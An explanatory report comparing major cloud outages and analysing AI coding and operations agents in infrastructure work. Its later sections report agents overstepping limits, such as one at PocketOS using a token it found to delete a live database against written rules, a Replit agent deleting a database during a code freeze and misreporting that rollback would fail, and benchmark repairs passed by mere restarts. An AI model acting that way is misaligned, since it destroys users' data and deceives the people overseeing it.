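A check can also be too strict. On 29 September 2026, a service behind Microsoft's AI products in Sweden received about 20 times its normal traffic after a routine deployment emptied its caches. Its health check required each copy of the program to connect to a database. The database was healthy, but the network connections were exhausted, so copies failed the check and restarted automatically, which left fewer to handle the load. According to Microsoft, engineers tried adding capacity for hours, but the service began to recover only when they removed the database connection from the health check, more than five and a half hours after the trouble began.

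## What the outages share and what limited the damage

Eight of the outages compare as follows. Recovery times run from the start of each outage.

| Outage | Who or what made the change | Reach | Time to spread | Check that failed | Time to find the cause | Time to recover | Hands on machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command, from a person or a program | All its services, worldwide | Minutes | Audit tool with a bug | Not published | About 6 hours | Yes, in the data centres |
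| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Engineers, with a new rule file | 8.5 million Windows computers | Up to 78 minutes | Validator with a wrong field count | At most 78 minutes for the faulty file | 10 days to about 99% of sensors | Yes, on crashed computers |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A quota policy with blank fields | Every region | Seconds | Regional rollout that never ran the faulty code | 10 minutes | 3 hours for most products | No |
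| AWS, October 2025 | DNS automation | One region, plus some sign-ins elsewhere | Immediate within the region | Age check that was out of date | 50 minutes | 14.5 hours | No |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | A customer, with a valid change | Worldwide | About 3 minutes | Health checks that ended too early | At most 1.5 hours | 8.4 hours | No |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Engineers, with a database permission change | Worldwide | Seconds for each bad file | Size limit that acted only on live servers | About 2 hours | 3 hours for core traffic | No |
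| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Engineers, turning off a test tool | 28% of HTTP traffic | 1 minute | No staged rollout for this setting | Under 25 minutes | 25 minutes | No |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Engineers, with a fix from July | Most Exchange Online users, worldwide | Weeks for the fix, under 2 hours for the failure | Load tests on weaker machines | 8 hours | 24 hours | Apparently not, but two restarts per server |

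In all eight outages, a routine operation triggered an existing software defect. In several, automation then made the outage worse while working as designed. Facebook's DNS servers withdrew themselves, AWS's health checks removed healthy equipment, and Microsoft's traffic management sent the load from frozen servers to the ones still running. These safeguards were all designed for a system that is mostly healthy. Capping how much they can remove or redirect at once would help. At Microsoft, a cap would still have left North America down but might have spared other regions.

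Only some of the outages fit the pattern of a single change pushed worldwide at once. The Google Cloud, Azure Front Door and both Cloudflare outages fit it well, and the CrowdStrike outage fits it roughly. The AWS outage began without a new release and stayed mostly within one region. Microsoft released its fix in stages that took weeks to reach every server, and the fix then did no visible harm for more than three months. The staged release didn't prevent Microsoft's outage, and staging wouldn't have stopped AWS's race condition either.

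Engineers spent about 70% of Cloudflare's November outage looking for the cause, and a third of Microsoft's, but only about 6% of the outages at AWS and Google. Better diagnostic tools could have saved Cloudflare an hour or more, but they would have saved AWS less than an hour out of more than fourteen.

Cloudflare recovered within a minute of reversing its December change because its servers were still running, the earlier setting was good, and the system that delivers settings still worked. In the slower recoveries, at least one of these conditions was missing. Facebook's engineers couldn't reach their routers, and the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed couldn't download the corrected file. Azure Front Door's latest backup contained the fault, and Microsoft 365 had no recent version without the defect.

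Having two different designs limited some of the damage. Cloudflare's December fault did not affect websites on its new proxy, and Microsoft Teams could switch from the failing Microsoft gateway to the other one. Maintaining two designs is expensive, though, and Cloudflare had two proxies only because it was still replacing one.

### Ten million machines in four rings

Suppose an operator has 10 million machines and releases a change in four rings, waiting an hour after each.

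| Hours after the start | Machines with the change | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 10,000,000 | 100% |

Suppose an update for 10 million machines is released in rings, or successive groups, and the first ring has 10,000 machines. A fault that crashes machines within minutes would affect only that ring. If each machine needs ten minutes of repair by hand, the repairs would take about 1,700 hours, compared with 1.7 million hours if the update had gone to every machine at once.

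If the fault appears only under peak traffic and the rollout starts at 10 PM, every ring will look healthy, the change will reach all 10 million machines by 1 AM, and they will fail together the next afternoon. Holding the first ring for a full day would catch this fault if those machines receive their normal share of the traffic. It wouldn't catch a fault that also needs a rarer condition, such as the extra Teams load at Microsoft.

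Faults that strike at random are harder to judge. If a fault crashes one machine in 100,000 each hour, the whole fleet would lose 100 machines an hour, but the first ring would expect only 0.1 crashes in its hour. The chance of seeing even one there is

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, the operator needs about three expected crashes, or 300,000 machine-hours. That takes 30 hours with 10,000 machines but only 3 hours with 100,000, so a larger ring can replace a much longer wait. In the hourly schedule, about 11 crashes would occur before the last step, ten of them among the million machines of the third ring. The monitoring would have to distinguish these crashes from ordinary failures.

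The choice of machines also matters. If 1% of the fleet has the newest processors, a random ring of 10,000 machines will include about 100 that have them. A ring of employees' laptops contains no servers, so even if it stays healthy, the operator learns nothing about how servers will behave.

### Speed against caution

The four-ring schedule delays an update by three hours for 90% of the machines. This delay hardly matters for a new button, but it matters for a security update if attackers are already breaking in. CrowdStrike described its rule files as a way to respond to threats "at operational speed". Attackers can also study a fix as soon as the first ring receives it and use what they learn against machines that don't have it yet.

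People who favor caution reply that a bad update can do more damage than the attack it was meant to prevent, and that it harms every customer on the same day. Either side can be right, depending on how fast the attack is spreading.

A rough comparison helps here. Let a be the chance per hour that attackers break into an unprotected machine, h the extra hours of delay, and p the chance that the update crashes every machine. If a break-in is as harmful as a crash, and ignoring the few crashes in the first ring, the two policies do equal expected harm when

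a × h = p.

With a made-up p of 1 in 10,000 and a delay of 3 hours, the break-even attack rate is 1 in 30,000 per hour, or about 333 break-ins an hour across the 10 million machines. Above that rate, sending the update everywhere at once does less expected harm. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a crash, the break-even rate falls to about 33 break-ins an hour.

A fast-spreading worm could easily pass either threshold. The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 wasn't urgent and presumably fell far short of both. The comparison also omits two facts: simultaneous crashes are worse than the same number spread over a year, which favours caution, and an intruder on one machine can often reach others, which favours speed.

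In practice, the dispute is mostly about how long to wait. Three 20-minute waits would fit within Henderson's one-hour goal for urgent security fixes at Microsoft. The argument for skipping the rings is weak, because even a ten-minute test on a few thousand machines would stop the most basic mistakes.

The order of the rings is a more awkward problem. Cloudflare updates its most critical groups of customers more slowly than its least critical ones. This is sensible for ordinary releases, but the customers attackers may most want to break into would be the last to get an urgent security fix.

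Caution also takes up engineers' time. Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that during a Code Red a company freezes unrelated engineering projects and assigns all available teams to the priority goal (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*).

### Repair tools that depend on the broken system

Most of these outages also disabled some of the tools needed to fix them. Facebook's engineers lost their remote access, AWS's engineers had to repair key internal tools before they could finish restoring DynamoDB, Cloudflare's staff logged in through Cloudflare's own products, and CrowdStrike's customers had remote-repair software that ran inside Windows, which was crashing.

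Dependency loops are easy to create because each dependency is reasonable by itself. Suppose a repair tool requires a login, the login service finds its servers through DNS, and the DNS servers get their data over the company network. Perhaps nobody has traced the whole chain, but if the network fails, the tool for repairing it fails too. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reported such a loop in 2021, when staff couldn't use a security login that ran on Facebook itself. This fits Facebook's account of losing internal tools along with DNS.

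CrowdStrike's customers may have had a similar problem with encrypted disks. According to *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an anonymous summary, many crashed computers each needed their own recovery key before a technician could repair them. A company that kept those keys on a Windows server running Falcon might have had to repair the server first.

Before building its backup access, Cloudflare audited the tools its engineers need to observe, debug and change the network for these loops. It also removed dependencies that its customer-facing services could run without. An audit finds only the loops that someone thinks to trace, so a drill in which engineers actually switch off the normal login is a stronger test.

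### When the traffic comes back

Finding and removing the fault doesn't end an outage if work has piled up in the meantime. Suppose a service normally receives L requests per hour, can handle C, and is down for D hours. If every request waits, D × L requests are waiting when it returns, and only the spare capacity, C − L, is available to clear them. Clearing them takes

D × L / (C − L) hours.

After a 24-hour outage, a system with 25% spare capacity needs four days to catch up, while one with double its normal capacity needs one day. Microsoft declared its email outage resolved about 12 hours after the impact ended, according to 365Fanatic, and Microsoft used those hours partly to clear delayed messages. By this formula, it would have needed three times its normal capacity if people had kept sending as much email as usual. They presumably sent much less, since most Exchange Online users couldn't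 open their mailboxes.

Websites often have less to catch up on, because people who can't load a page give up. But apps that retry automatically can send far more requests than usual when service returns, and a server that has just restarted may freeze again. Rayad Kamal Ayub, a cybersecurity specialist quoted in Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026), warned that a machine that restarts successfully may still be unable to sustain normal demand.

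One remedy is load shedding, in which a system deliberately rejects or postpones some work so that the rest succeeds. When AWS's Lambda service was short of capacity, its engineers postponed jobs that could wait and gave priority to requests that needed an immediate answer. They had cleared the postponed jobs by 2:15 PM. Microsoft has made load shedding part of its Code Red work.

Some components also stay broken after the original fault is fixed. A part of Lambda that collects messages from customers' queues failed during the DynamoDB outage and didn't recover by itself. Engineers restored it at 4:40 AM, more than two hours after repairing the database's DNS records, and finished processing the waiting messages by 6:00 AM.

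Businesses that use a failed service have their own repairs to make. Cole Goodwin, a technology executive quoted in Khaleej Times, pointed out that a merchant needs to know whether a payment went through before retrying it. Otherwise the shopper may be charged twice. Software can prevent this by giving each payment a unique number and ignoring repeats, but someone has to build that in before an outage.

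### Dependence on a few providers

The AWS outage took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reported that the Azure Front Door outage nine days later affected an airline, an airport and a telecommunications company. Even a company that managed to move from AWS to Azure in those nine days would have been exposed to the second outage.

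The obvious alternative is to use two providers at once. Suppose each is down for 10 hours a year, at unrelated times. A service that can run on either one is down only when both are, which is

10 × 10 / 8,760 ≈ 0.011 hours, or about 41 seconds a year.

This large improvement requires a complete working copy of the service at each provider. Many companies instead put their website with one provider and their database with another. A service that needs both is down for about 20 hours a year, twice as long as with a single provider.

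Hidden links between providers reduce the benefit further. If both copies use the same login service and it is down for 3 hours a year, the company will be down for at least 3 hours. The Google Cloud outage in June 2025 also disrupted parts of Cloudflare, so a customer that used one as a backup for the other might have lost some of both. Philip F. Ma, an investor quoted in Khaleej Times, said that buying another application offers limited protection if it depends on the same systems that are down. During the Microsoft outage, for example, Anthropic's AI assistant returned errors for many requests to search customers' Microsoft mail and calendars, according to IBTimes UK.

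Spreading services across providers has drawbacks that may be easy to overlook after a major outage. A second copy costs money every day, and the company has to keep its data, permissions and settings consistent in two unfamiliar sets of tools. A backup that nobody uses may not work when needed. Switching to it can also cause problems, as an automatic switch of gateways did in Microsoft's outage. Large providers probably also run their systems more reliably than most of their customers could, although a list of the providers' worst outages can't establish that.

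A choice of provider can be reasonable for each customer and still leave society worse off. If ten hospitals in a city each lose their computer systems for ten hours a year on different days, ambulances can go to the other nine. If all ten use the same provider and lose their systems on the same day, there is nowhere to send the patients. No hospital can solve this by itself, so the risk of simultaneous outages is a better reason for governments to worry about concentration than average downtime.

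Australia used an agreement with Microsoft to seek priority treatment during the November recovery. That may help Australia, but engineers can't give everyone priority.

For most organisations, a small fallback for the few functions they can't lose is probably a better purchase than a full second copy of the main system. It is cheaper and can share much less with the main system. A hospital, for example, could keep the day's patient lists on a computer that works without the internet, though it would have to use that computer regularly to know that it works.

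### Evidence written by the operators

Almost everything known about the causes of these outages comes from the companies responsible. Outside measurements can often confirm when and where a service failed, but they rarely show why.

The companies also largely decide what to explain. AWS promises a public summary after an issue with "broad and significant customer impact" that also meets certain technical conditions, and keeps each summary available for at least five years. Smaller failures and near misses, which might involve the same defects, mostly stay private. APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes* called Facebook's first report "not exactly a stellar contribution" and found it short enough to reprint in full. More than four years later, the blog post *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) still relied on Facebook's follow-up report for the cause.

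Early explanations deserve particular caution. Microsoft corrected its first account of the Azure Front Door outage and changed its explanation for the missing gateway capacity in 2026. Australia's home affairs minister said the 2026 outage was not a cyberattack, but he was relaying Microsoft's assessment, as Khaleej Times noted, not the findings of an independent investigation.

Operators' statements are more credible when they make the operator look worse. Microsoft conceded in its final report that maintenance, the Teams traffic and the North American peak would together normally be "within normal operating parameters", so they would not have caused the Outlook outage without the defect. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* blamed an unlucky combination of events, which is a more comforting explanation for the company.

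Leaked documents add some detail but can be hard to interpret. In a memo that Reuters reviewed, Microsoft's Lamanna is quoted as saying that the failed component had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". IBTimes UK took this as a comment on the component's history, which would mean that Microsoft had tolerated trouble for a decade. He may instead have meant that one outage used up ten years of permitted downtime, in which case the component had a good record until November. The second reading is possible because 24 hours is about 0.03% of ten years, and a target of 99.97% availability would be plausible for such a service.

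## Outages and data losses involving AI agents, 2025 and 2026

As far as the public evidence shows, no AI agent had caused a global outage by the end of November 2026. An AI agent takes actions itself to carry out a task, such as running commands. Coding agents often work with the permissions of the engineer who started them. The damage linked to AI agents so far includes an outage of one AWS service in part of China, some lost orders at Amazon's online shop, and deleted databases and files.

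The evidence is also weaker than for the large outages. Most of it comes from leaked documents, unnamed employees, customers' angry posts and short corporate denials.

### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

Amazon launched its coding agent, Kiro, in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use, and the system was down for 13 hours, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report.

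An environment is the servers, settings and data that a program runs on. Deleting and rebuilding a test environment is a normal way to fix it, because no customers are using it. If the environment is live, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February 2026. It confirmed an outage in December but said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions. Customers use Cost Explorer to see what they are spending on AWS, so their websites and databases would have kept running. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

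Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Despite their dispute, Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree that someone had too much access and that the service went down. In its rebuttal, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and it called the interruption brief without giving a duration. The sources said AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them, with the same access, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

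Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, but an experienced engineer would probably have thought twice before deleting a live system. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures, which would have made its defence much stronger.

The most important unknown is whether a person approved the deletion. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation before it acts unless the user changes that setting. So either an engineer approved a bad plan, or the setting had been changed and nobody reviewed the plan. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the second.

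AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review is a sensible precaution against human mistakes too, so The Decoder makes a weak objection when it says the new rule fits poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*).

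Amazon and its employees both have possible motives for slanting their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and wanted 80% of its own developers to use it every week, according to Engadget. Employees who disliked that target may have been more willing to talk to a reporter. The Kiro outage is easy to confuse with the much larger AWS outage two months earlier, which lasted about as long but was caused by DNS automation and involved no AI agent.

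### Amazon's online shop, March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. Details have emerged about two of them, which happened on 2 and 5 March. The figures below come from internal documents that Business Insider obtained and NDTV summarised, and the description of the 5 March outage comes from *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

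| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong for shoppers | Wrong delivery times at checkout | No access to checkout, prices or account information, for six hours |
| Reported lost orders | 120,000, with 1.6 million errors | 6.3 million |
| Reported cause | Partly Q, Amazon's AI assistant | A change that skipped the formal documentation and approval process |
| Reported AI involvement | Yes | None |

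The outage with no reported AI role therefore caused more than 50 times as many lost orders as the outage with a reported AI role. Amazon has not publicly confirmed either number. Some lost orders may not be lost sales, since shoppers who couldn't pay during the outage might have bought the same item later.

In a second rebuttal on 11 March, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't give the incident's date, but if the Business Insider documents are accurate, it must have been 2 March.

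An engineer, not an AI agent, made the faulty change on 2 March, following advice that an AI tool had taken from an old wiki page. The tool's mistake resembles that of CrowdStrike's validator, which also relied on a description that didn't match the real system. Amazon goes too far when it calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because the advice came from the tool, even if the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki page directly.

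Amazon also conceded that its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. This is probably the more useful lesson for the company, since engineers can get bad advice from a colleague or an old manual as easily as from an AI tool.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company publicly attributed the 5 March outage at the time to "a software code deployment". That fits the internal account of a change that bypassed the approval process. More than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector.

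The strongest evidence of a wider AI problem is a document Amazon prepared for a meeting on 10 March. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Amazon may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or somebody may have checked the incidents and found the claim was wrong. CNBC's documents lend some support to the first explanation, because in them Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the technology behind Amazon's online shop, acknowledged that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI.

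Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked the two rebuttals and judged that Amazon's communications had moved from "informing" to "coping". But the rebuttals make specific claims, and a false one would be risky when so many employees are willing to talk to reporters.

### Which approval rules Amazon introduced

News reports described two sets of new rules, and Amazon has denied only one of them.

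The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

Business Insider reported that Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 of its store's most important systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says these include ordering and payments. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to use a tool that records changes and approvals. A separate automated system enforced the company's central reliability rules. Treadwell described the aim as "controlled friction".

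The reset reportedly applied to changes to these systems whether or not an engineer had used AI, so it is consistent with Amazon's denial. It was also a better response to the damage than a rule about AI would have been, because most of the reported lost orders came from a change that had skipped the approval process. It would have helped less with the advice on 2 March, unless one of the two reviewers had known that the wiki page was out of date.

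### PocketOS, April 2026

The clearest case of an agent doing serious damage by itself comes from PocketOS, a small American company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post on X. He was using Cursor, a coding agent made by Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Information Age and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* between them give these steps:

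1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details.
3. It found an API token stored elsewhere, for an unrelated purpose. Such a token works like a password that one program uses to give commands to another.
4. It used the token to tell Railway, the company's cloud provider, to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage.
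5. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and he had given it written safety rules that should have prevented this.

PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, and Crane initially wrote that all reservations since then were gone. The Indian Express reported that the company had restored part of its data but still had significant gaps. Meanwhile, some of PocketOS's customers could not look up their own reservations. Crane later posted that Railway had recovered the more recent data too, according to Information Age. Accounts that still describe three months of lost bookings are out of date, though it is unclear whether every record was recovered.

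Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. His critics replied that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he answered. This is a weak defence, because an agent can use any credential it can read, including one the owner has forgotten. But Crane has a good case against Railway's design. A provider can limit a token to certain commands or to the staging environment, and can keep backups where a command that deletes the data won't delete them too. Either measure would have prevented most of the damage, even if the agent had still found the token.

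He also argues persuasively that written instructions to a language model are "advisory, not enforcing". They make some actions less likely, whereas a token without permission to delete makes deletion impossible.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and the commands it ran are much better evidence. Crane asked for the explanation after the deletion, and a language model can write a plausible, apologetic one from the record of the conversation alone.

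Railway published its own account four days later. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer there, said the company had changed its API and that the same thing "can't happen moving forward". An agent could still find a token for another provider that hasn't made such a change.

In a well-known case from July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. As with the PocketOS "confession", the agent's account of the damage was unreliable.

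### Later data losses

Similar reports continued through the second half of 2026, most of them about one person or one company.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data, and Antipov presents the case as a lesson in the dangers of unrestricted permissions. The agent at PocketOS looked for a way around an obstacle, whereas this one apparently took a reasonable action on the wrong database. People also mistake live systems for test ones, which is one reason many companies give the two separate passwords.

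In September, a developer alleged that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, about 466 files a second, someone watching the screen would have lost thousands of files before they could stop it.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files from Dropbox, an online storage service, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports.

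The most expensive of the later cases is also the most uncertain. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a television competition. Its sources said that Mastiff, the production company, had given the agent access to its server shortly before the files disappeared. The raw footage survived, but Mastiff must re-edit the whole season, and the broadcaster TV4 has postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

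TV4 confirmed that a technical breakdown had deleted the files and that the backup system had failed. It blamed "the human factor". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* takes this as a denial that AI was responsible, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that TV4's programme director didn't entirely rule out AI involvement. "The human factor" could also mean that a person gave an agent access it shouldn't have had, much as Amazon described the Kiro outage. No statement identifies which program or person ran the deletion, so the agent's role remains an allegation.

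How much people lost in these cases depended largely on their backups. Baude's backups were in a separate service and he recovered everything, whereas the television producers had no working backups.

### How often agents cause damage

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, reports 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without any attacker. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* adds that researchers went through 7,246 public reports of incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. They found actual damage in 137 cases, and in 65 of these the agent had deleted data. The figure of 188 presumably reflects a looser definition of harm than the 137.

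In almost all the cases, the agent had access to a command line or a code repository and didn't ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. This is plausible for deletions like the one at PocketOS, but less certain when tired engineers confirm dozens of commands an hour. Cyera also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about their agents.

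The count of 65 deletions doesn't measure how risky an agent is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed in the same period. The count is probably also incomplete, since a company that loses data and then restores it has little reason to tell the public. Some entries may not belong in the count. RIAMO's examples include the AWS outage of December 2025 as a case of damage by an agent, without mentioning that Amazon disputes this.

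### Suspicions after the outages of November 2026

Many people online suspected rogue AI agents when Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, several banks and other services failed within days of one another in November 2026, but there is no good evidence for this. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that Microsoft denied it and that Bryan Bedford, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the air traffic failure. Bedford spoke one day after the failure, while investigators were still looking for the root cause, so his statement is weaker evidence than the findings of a finished investigation would be.

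Analysts at the research firm Forrester likewise called the outages "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems", according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*.

A more serious theory is that AI contributes to outages indirectly. AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people did, and companies rush to fix them before attackers can use them. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in its October update, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. If each fix had the same small chance of breaking something, the monthly risk would be roughly eight times as high. According to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, thought this rush was the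 likely explanation. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, suspected that it also caused a failure on an internal network at the National Security Agency.

The theory is reasonable in general but doesn't fit the known causes well. Microsoft didn't rush out its July fix, and nothing in its report suggests that AI had found the earlier problem. The problems in air traffic control and at JPMorgan involved hardware. Neuberger's example may be a better fit, but she called it a suspicion, and the network is classified.

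## How well AI agents perform in infrastructure operations

Cloud providers already sell AI agents for repairing broken systems. Controlled tests can measure how often such agents fail, which lists of accidents can't do because they leave out the successes. Researchers break a system on purpose, ask an agent to repair it, and record whether it succeeds.

### What AWS and Microsoft let their agents do

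AWS DevOps Agent investigates failures in a customer's systems. It was in public preview until 30 March 2026. When a customer enables it through AWS Support, AWS creates a role for it with read-only permissions. The agent also gets view-only access to Kubernetes, software that runs and connects programs across many machines, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*. Customers can grant it more than the standard permissions, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026).

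The agent can also make changes if the customer sets up a second role. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, dated 23 June 2026, supplies permissions for changes that an operator has approved. According to the AWS user guide, quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, this role sets the maximum permissions the agent can have. An operator must still approve each action just before the agent takes it, and the agent's session then covers only that operation.

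Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online services running. Microsoft says the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, including one that gives other accounts access to a system. It immediately runs commands that only read information. Commands that change something need approval in Review mode, but the agent runs them without approval in Autonomous mode. Review is the default, according to *Run Modes*, a demonstration site.

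The agent normally uses its own account, and the customer decides what that account can access. Autonomous mode doesn't add permissions, because Microsoft treats approval and access as separate conditions. If the account lacks a permission, an administrator can let the agent use the administrator's permissions for one operation, and the result includes the name of the person who authorised it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a junior engineer requests a fix but only an administrator can approve it.

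A customer who gives the Azure agent broad access and selects Autonomous mode removes both barriers. Microsoft advises starting in Review mode and switching to Autonomous mode once the customer is confident. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, sets a stricter standard, under which an agent should get more authority only after tests at that level of authority show that it restores service with acceptable side effects.

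People rarely refuse an agent's requests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests, though most of those requests may well be harmless.

### How researchers build a fault

Two benchmarks from 2025, AIOpsLab and ITBench, set the pattern for later tests. According to *RIVA* (2026), AIOpsLab, from Microsoft Research, starts a small cloud application, sends it simulated traffic and introduces a fault. The agent may have to detect, locate, explain or repair the fault.

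Both benchmarks defined repair loosely. AIOpsLab required every service to be running afterwards, and ITBench required the alert to clear. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) reports that a program that just kept restarting things could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. Agents could also find the program causing the fault and switch it off.

SREGym has 90 problems and hides the machinery that creates them. One problem works like this:

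1. The benchmark starts a small social network, made up of many cooperating programs, and sends it simulated users.
2. It gives the program that handles user accounts the wrong network port, so other programs can't connect to it.
3. The agent can read performance figures, logs and records of individual requests, and can run Kubernetes commands.
4. The agent submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis needs a score of at least seven ninths.
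5. The agent attempts a repair and reports that it has finished. The benchmark then checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

The language model's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on each problem. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Stratus is a research agent built for operations.

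| Agent and model | 34 problems from the 2025 benchmarks | 43 similar problems | 13 new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The last column is based on only 39 runs per agent. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 7 of them (17.9%), and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 33%. Claude Code's score on the new problems rose to 48.7%, probably by chance, when the researchers added unrelated disturbances to distract it. But all four combinations did much worse on the new problems, so the drop itself is less likely to be due to chance.

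Some of the new problems resemble the large outages more closely than the old ones did. One recreates a congestive collapse like the one in AWS's EC2 service. Its programs give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry up to 30 times. The system receives 3,000 requests a second, and its processor is briefly overloaded. The retries keep the system overloaded after the processor has recovered. No agent identified both the retry settings and the shortage of computing power in any problem of this type. In another problem, with a simulated disk fault, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application and never examined the disk.

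Agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% after a wrong one, depending on the agent and the conditions. When the diagnosis was wrong, they sometimes succeeded by trying one change after another. On a live system, each failed attempt could affect customers.

### What the strongest models can repair

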